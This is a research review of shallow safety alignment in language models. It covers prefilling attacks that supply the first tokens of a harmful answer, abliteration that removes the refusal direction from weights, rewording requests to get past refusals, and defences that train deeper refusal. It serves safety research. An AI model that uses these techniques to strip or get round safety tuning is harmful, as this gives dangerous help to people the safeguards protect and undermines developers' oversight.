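If refusal depends on the first few tokens of a model's answer, the model should stop refusing when someone else writes those tokens. Chat users usually can't do this, but researchers can. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests. When they supplied 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

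Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut the refusal rates of several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so some of the responses they counted as failures may have given little useful help.

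Protecting the first tokens is a more revealing test. Qi and colleagues changed the objective for further training so that the usual update at token t is multiplied by

w(t) = 2 × σ(β(t) × log(p₀ / p))

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the token, p is its current probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as p rises above p₀. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight is 0.02 if β is 2, but still 0.89 if β is 0.1. The researchers used larger values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

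After ordinary training on 100 harmful examples, the Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests, compared with 4.6% after training with the new objective. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The new objective also helped when the training data was harmless. Ordinary training on summaries raised Llama-2's rate to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% under the new objective, which produced summaries that were nearly as good. This is strong evidence that refusals in these models depend mainly on the first few tokens. The new objective offers no protection against someone who has the weights and can choose a different objective.

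### Restoring refusal later in a response

Shallow alignment can be avoided. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 on 256 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. In about half of the training examples, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
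|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised strings added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Such a large effect from so few examples suggests that a model can quite easily learn to refuse at later tokens when the data train it to do so. This is evidence that weak training signals are not the whole explanation.

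The protection weakens in longer responses. Zhang and colleagues supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer to a Gemma-2 9B model trained in this way. The model refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four test sets, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues argue that models should learn to return to a refusal after harmful text anywhere in a response, not just near the start. Young proposes a penalty with a similar aim, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a word such as "Sorry" after a harmful opening. Adding 5 would raise a probability of 1% to 60%. But a model can write "Sorry" and still go on to help, so it might learn another shallow habit from a penalty based on single words.

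Bach and colleagues reduced harmful answers by penalising the tokens that a base model favours more than its tuned version does. Applying the penalty while Llama-3.1 8B generated text cut the rate of harmful answers after a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. Building a version of the penalty into the weights of Llama-2 gave a rate of 0.5%, close to the 0.8% from Qi and colleagues' training. Many of the penalised tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words, so the method probably works by exaggerating everything that tuning changed rather than by suppressing harmful words.

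*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) makes training harder by randomly removing the refusal direction, so that the model has to rebuild its ability to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early decision but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision. The training made the replies themselves safer, but overwriting that decision could still make them safer or less safe, so an early point of failure remains.

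The most informative method needs no training. Zhang and colleagues paused a response partway through and inserted the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Models that had been writing harmful text often refused at that point. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The models could evidently still refuse late in a response, but tuning had tied this ability to the tokens that come just before an answer. This fits the finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that refusal forms while a model processes the template.

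### What tuning reuses and what it adds

Studies of the refusal direction seem to conflict on whether base and tuned models refuse in the same way. Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and applied them to the base versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the direction made the base model refuse more, and removing it ended nearly all refusals. Du and colleagues did the reverse, applying directions from base models to tuned ones, and got much weaker results.

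| Tuned model | Harmful requests refused | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Harmless requests refused, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

These results are compatible because the experiments test different things. A tuned model's direction works in a base model if the base model's later layers already turn that signal into a refusal. A base model's direction works in a tuned model only if it captures the signal the tuned model uses, and it often doesn't.

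Part of the problem is that a base model gives a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Llama-3.1's base version refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. The Llama directions also came from different token positions, which could make them look less alike than they are. But the transfer sometimes worked. Removing the base direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, and adding it to a Llama model with only instruction tuning made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

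Tuning therefore seems to reuse much of the base model, including its knowledge, its ability to continue a refusal and some of the mechanism that produces refusals. It may also reuse the base model's recognition of harm. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites earlier work which found that pretrained models can already recognise harmful requests, and that tuning connects this recognition to refusal. Tuning adds a stronger and more reliable connection, which partly uses new directions. LLaMA 1 may have needed more new mechanisms than the other models, since removing the refusal direction didn't stop its base version from refusing.

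In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for this connection in the weights by copying parts of safety-tuned models into matching models without that tuning. They used two pairs of models and three sets of 30 harmful requests, all of which the tuned model refused and its partner answered. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made the untuned models refuse 4 to 27 of the 30 requests in each set. Copying the attention layers, which move information between tokens, made them refuse 0 to 10.

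When the researchers copied the feed-forward layers in blocks of four, layers 8 to 11 increased refusals the most in all six comparisons. Copying more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers don't each contribute a fixed amount. In one pair, copying all the feed-forward layers made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

The comparison favours feed-forward layers because, in Llama-3.1 8B, they hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers. The model pairs also differ in more than safety tuning. One of the models without safety tuning is a reasoning model, not a true base model, and the safety-tuned Llama model had also received ordinary instruction tuning.

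*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that safety depends on a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and that spreading it across more heads makes models more robust. This can be true even if copying attention layers has little effect, because a few heads may carry information needed for refusal while the feed-forward layers turn that information into a decision.

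### Does shallow alignment explain failures under paraphrase?

Someone who rewords a request doesn't write any of the response. The model chooses its own first words, and the new wording makes it less likely to choose a refusal. Shallow alignment matters only after that, when the model has started to answer and could still stop. A simple formula separates the two steps:

p(harmful answer) = (1 − s) × (1 − c)

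Here s is the chance that the model starts with a refusal, and c is the chance that it switches to a refusal after starting to answer. Suppose s is 98% for a command and 60% for the same request phrased as a conditional.

| Chance of turning back | Command | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 38% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 8% |

Deeper refusal makes the model much safer for both forms of the request, but the conditional form is still 20 times as likely as the other to get a harmful answer. Only training that changes the model's first decision to answer or refuse can close that gap.

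The available evidence fits this picture. In tests by Klerings and colleagues, training a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful response only slightly narrowed the gap between commands and the worst grammatical form. The model had ten tries at each request, and one failure to switch counted against it, so the training may have helped more on a single try. Qi and colleagues also say that shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability.

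Shallow alignment helps explain how bad the failures are. Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse only commands, and it answered almost as many harmful requests phrased as conditionals as the version with no safety examples. The safety training had little effect once the wording had got past the model's first decision about whether to refuse.

Checking the response as it develops could help catch harmful requests that have been reworded, even though it doesn't address why rewording works. In Llama-3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless conversations looked much alike just before the answer began and became easier to tell apart as it grew longer. The early activations may have been more distinct than they looked, because the plots reduced them to two dimensions, which loses information, and other researchers have detected harm at the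 end of the request. Still, harm plausibly becomes easier to detect as the answer develops, because a working method for fraud is recognisable whether the user asked for it in the past tense or as a command.

Lyu and colleagues ran the closest test of deeper refusal on reworded requests. They trained Llama-2's chat version to return to a refusal at random points in harmful text, then tried two attacks in which another model rewrites each request. Out of only 200 requests, the number that got harmful answers fell from 15 to 2 (7.5% to 1.0%) for one attack and from 11 to 2 (5.5% to 1.0%) for the other. They didn't run these attacks on a model with the same amount of ordinary refusal training, which might have done as well. None of these studies measured both chances, s and c, for each grammatical form, which would show how much each weakness contributes.

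## What models with refusal removed show

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that they can no longer change its activations along the refusal direction. The edit doesn't train the model on harmful answers, so it is very unlikely to add harmful knowledge.

An abliterated model is a better comparison for a tuned model than a base model is, because it still follows instructions in the usual chat format. When researchers give the abliterated model and the original tuned model the same prompts, most of the difference between their answers should come from refusal.

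Some of the difference between an abliterated model and its original can come from other changes, because many abliterated models are third-party releases whose makers may have altered more than refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that one edited Gemma 4 release came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the system prompt. He discarded the results and ran the model again with the original's template. Keeping them would have mixed the template's effects with those of removing refusal.

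### Do newer models keep more of their refusals?

The developer of a newer removal method reported that the older, direction-based methods increasingly fail on recent models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young tested this claim on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and one optimisation-based method, which doesn't assume that refusal lies along particular directions. WildGuard labelled the responses to 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

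The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages over the methods.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
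| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

After direction-based removal, the newer model refused more often than the older one in four of the five pairs, but only the OLMo pair is good evidence that refusal was harder to remove from the newer model. The two OLMo models refused about equally often before the removal. Afterwards, the older one still refused 21% of the prompts on average, and the newer one refused 58%.

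In both Qwen pairs, the newer model already refused more than the older one before editing, and that gap accounts for nearly all of the difference that remained afterward. The newer Mistral model also refused more before editing, but that gap disappeared afterward. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. After editing, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those requests, but 6.8 points lower on the four public prompt sets.

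Chance could also account for much of the variation. Young searched for the best edit only once per method in the four larger pairs. When he repeated the search in the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate after editing changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. In the second run, one difference between the older and newer model fell from 14.2 points to zero. The OLMo increase was the only one larger than this kind of variation under both ways he modelled it.

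Even that increase disappeared when refusal was removed with an optimisation-based method, so it reflects resistance to one type of edit. The models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training, and any of these differences could make an edit less effective even if safety training had not improved.

When an edit fails to remove refusal, the model can easily seem resistant to editing in general. One direction-based edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the prompts, about as many as the unedited model, while the optimisation-based edit left it refusing 0.6%. Young also limited how far each edit could change the model. He tested eight public abliterated models for comparison, and four refused less than his best version of the same model, in one case 1.4% compared with 14.0%. His rates are therefore upper limits on how much refusal would remain after a more determined attempt to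 remove it.

### Safety pretraining and other defences

The models from *Safety Pretraining* kept most of their safety when Maini and colleagues trained them further on mathematics. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test on six versions of the 1.7-billion-weight model, each pretrained on a different mix of data, and on four widely used open models. They subtracted a refusal direction from each model's activations as it ran, which they also call abliteration, and gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after this change.

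After the edit to remove refusal, the version with the full recipe (safe text, rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and warning tokens) still refused most harmful prompts and lost the fewest refusals. The version with only safe and rewritten text had refused the most harmful prompts before the edit, but it answered many of them afterwards. A developer who compared only the unedited models would therefore have picked one whose refusals were easier to remove. Adding either refusal dialogues or warning tokens to the rewritten text helped the model keep more of its refusals after the edit.

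Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of data spreads safety more widely through a model, while training on refusals alone is fragile. The results fit the first claim, though the researchers didn't measure how widely safety spread. They didn't test the second, because no version had refusal dialogues without the rewritten text. One of the ordinary models, Qwen3, lost no refusals. It may be robust, or the researchers may have estimated its refusal direction badly.

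Other defences add training after pretraining. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that its method cut the success of attacks by about 95% across four model families. The six attacks included removing the refusal direction but not further training on harmful data. Young's review of earlier work cites several other results:

- Adversarial training cut the success of removing the refusal direction from 53% to 10% in Llama-3 8B.
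- Training on longer refusals limited the loss of refusals under abliteration to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% without it.
- A method that misleads the search for the refusal direction cut the success of one attack from 88.7% to 18%.

These figures depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In another study that Young cites, attackers could try 96 different edits to Llama-3.1 8B and keep the best. They succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defended models and 99% of the time against the undefended one. Developers had designed those defences to resist harmful further training, so the result shows that protection against one kind of tampering may not carry over to another, but it doesn't refute the defences in the list. Similarly, training R2D2 against optimised strings did not protect it against requests reworded in the past tense.

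Another defence trains the model so that, once someone has removed its refusals, it gives false answers to most hazardous requests. This defence doesn't try to preserve refusal, so a count of refusals would rate it as a complete failure, even though the attacker gets little real help.

### Willingness and ability

An edited model that agrees to help may still not know how. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure both willingness and ability. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated how dangerous a model is in use as

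effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. Most of the test questions are harmless, so even a safety-tuned model will answer them. The safety gap is the difference in compliance rate times accuracy between the model with its refusals removed and the model as released. The model with its refusals removed is a substitute for a helpful-only model.

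On questions about biological weapons, most of the original Llama 3 models complied less than 5% of the time, while versions with refusal removed complied up to 95% of the time. Removing refusal barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. If compliance went from 5% to 95% in both models, compliance multiplied by accuracy would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The safety gap therefore grows with model size, and the researchers found the same pattern in Qwen2.5.

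The product is a rough measure. Each test question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, 55% accuracy means it can answer 40% of them, and 85% means it can answer 80%. The measure therefore makes small models look more capable than they are and understates how much the largest one adds. It also assumes that a model that can pick the right option could write a correct answer to an open question, which is much harder. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may also overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in the test.

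A more direct test checks whether the model did what the user asked. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of a Qwen2.5 coding model to rewrite safe programs to contain a common security flaw. Automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the tools flagged. Abliteration cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at all three sizes.

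| Model size | Requests refused before editing | Flaw added successfully after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Almost none | 25% to 48% |
| 7B | 73% in one set of programs, 5% in another | 89% to 90% |
| 14B | 100% | 88% to 97% |

The largest model already had the ability but had refused to use it. Removing refusal could add little to the smallest model's results because it already complied. When the researchers gave the 7B model a similar instruction with descriptions and programs from two collections, its refusal rate differed by 68 points between the collections. Both the programs and the descriptions differed, so this isn't a paraphrase test, but it suggests that the context around a request can strongly affect whether a model refuses.

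Removing refusal can raise a model's compliance with unsafe requests far more than its performance on legitimate work. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested small open models on legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on requests for misuse. Removing a single refusal direction while the models ran raised the average score on the security work from 0.46 to 0.50 and the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. Training the models on similar security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13, so their low scores had come mostly from a lack of skill.

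However, the two rates come from different prompts. The models may already have refused little of the legitimate work, in which case removing refusal could not have improved their results on it much. The results also don't show how useful the answers to the misuse requests were, and the full test set had only ten such requests.

Removing refusal does not consistently help larger models working as agents either. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared recent DeepSeek and GLM models with abliterated versions made by third parties. In isolated test environments, the models had to exploit known flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) or trigger known flaws in other software (CyberGym). An automatic check determined whether each attempt worked.

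| Model and test | Tasks | Original succeeded | Abliterated version succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it would not be if one of the abliterated version's successes had been a tie. The researchers also compared results from online services running other copies of the models on the same 120 tasks. In that comparison, the original GLM did better, with 69 successes to 56.

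Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who work at the company Superagent, also looked for refusals in the original models' runs. They found none, including in the 41 cases where only the abliterated version succeeded. But their excerpts contained text from fewer than a fifth of the messages, so they could have missed some. If the original models rarely refused these tasks, refusal rarely prevented them from succeeding. The study is therefore better evidence of how useful abliteration is for this kind of work than of how much refusal limits what models can do on other tasks.

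### Did tuning only hide the answers?

Abliteration provides good evidence for part of the idea that safety tuning only hides a model's answers. The 14B coding model refused every request before the edit and succeeded at nearly all of them afterward. The edit taught it nothing about the task, so it must already have had the ability.

Calling this knowledge "hidden" is slightly misleading, though. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, the Llama models showed the same knowledge on harmless questions before and after refusal was removed. Refusal training had only stopped them from applying that knowledge to certain requests.

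It's harder to show that tuning did nothing else, or that the edited model gives the answer the original would have given if it hadn't refused. Abliteration changes more than refusal. Fafuła had two pairs of original and abliterated models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks. All the models got the same written evidence and made 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove.

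The abliterated models still predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. This may be because the refusal direction overlaps with a more general kind of caution. But a general loss of caution should also make models more confident. The abliterated Qwen was more confident than the original, by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma was very slightly less confident.

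Both edited models came from the same maker, so another maker's versions might behave differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an abliterated model answers as the original would have if it hadn't refused. Its answer to a harmful request might be bolder or include fewer warnings.

The edit can also damage a model's other abilities. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of removing refusal and found that scores on school mathematics changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points. The largest drop was about a quarter of that model's original score. In the 2026 comparison, average scores over five tests changed by between +0.9 and −4.2 points for the main set of edited models, so large losses are avoidable but still common enough to matter. When an abliterated model gives a wrong answer, the original model may have been able to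 answer correctly.

Many responses that aren't refusals are of little use. In the 2026 comparison, a separate classifier labelled only 75.1% of the non-refusals from the four larger pairs as harmful. The rest could include evasive, confused or harmless replies. The length limit cut off about two thirds of the non-refusals from all five pairs, and nobody tested whether the instructions in any of them would work.

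Keyword rules make the effect of removal even harder to judge. They agreed fairly well with WildGuard on the unedited models (a kappa of 0.73) but much less on the edited ones (0.39). On full responses from edited models, the keyword rule gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's on average, mainly because long answers often contained warnings near the end. On the first 100 tokens, the average rates were nearly equal, but the two methods still differed by 7 points for a typical model, with the keyword rule higher for some models and lower for others. No one labelled these responses by hand, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate. Young's 2025 refusal rates come entirely from a keyword rule, and he calls them coarse proxies.

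Failed removal of refusal is even weaker evidence about what the original model knew than successful removal. If an edited model correctly answers a harmful request, the original had the knowledge. If it keeps refusing, the knowledge may be missing, or the edit may have failed, as it did in one version of Gemma 4. A model that stops refusing but answers badly may never have had the knowledge or may have lost it in the edit. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to remove refusal in several ways and test the same ability on harmless tasks.

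None of these studies gave an edited model the same request in several wordings. Doing so would help explain why models fail to refuse paraphrased requests. Suppose the original model refuses a request phrased as a command but answers it when phrased as a conditional. If the edited model answered both equally well, the difference in the original would probably come from refusal. If the edited model gave a more useful answer to the conditional, the wording would be affecting the quality of the answer as well as whether the model refuses.

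### What refusals show about open-weight models

An open-weight model's refusal rate is poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who edits its weights, because it measures only how the released version responds. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original Llama models, whatever their size. Testing only the released versions would therefore have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest, although it contained far more knowledge. As of July 2025, the researchers had found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with refusal removed, but practices may have changed since.

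Testing only whether the edited model complies would overstate what it can do. The 3B coding model complied with nearly every request but failed at least half of the time. The most useful figure is how often a model with refusal removed succeeds at harmful tasks or safe substitutes for them. As models improve, their inability to do these tasks offers less protection, so developers would need to repeat the measurement for each release.

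Young recommends that auditors use at least two kinds of removal, run each more than once, take prompts from several sources, and have people check a sample of the automatic labels. His own results show the risk of a narrower audit. The newer model resisted direction-based removal in the OLMo pair but not in the Mistral pair, so an auditor who tested only one pair would have drawn a misleading conclusion about newer models in general.

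Refusal still matters in open-weight models, because most users never edit the weights and a model that refuses consistently won't give them harmful help by accident. It matters more in hosted models, whose weights users can't access. Rewording a request is one of the few ways an ordinary user can get around a refusal in a hosted model, so refusal rates across many wordings are much better evidence of what that user could get than they are for open-weight models.
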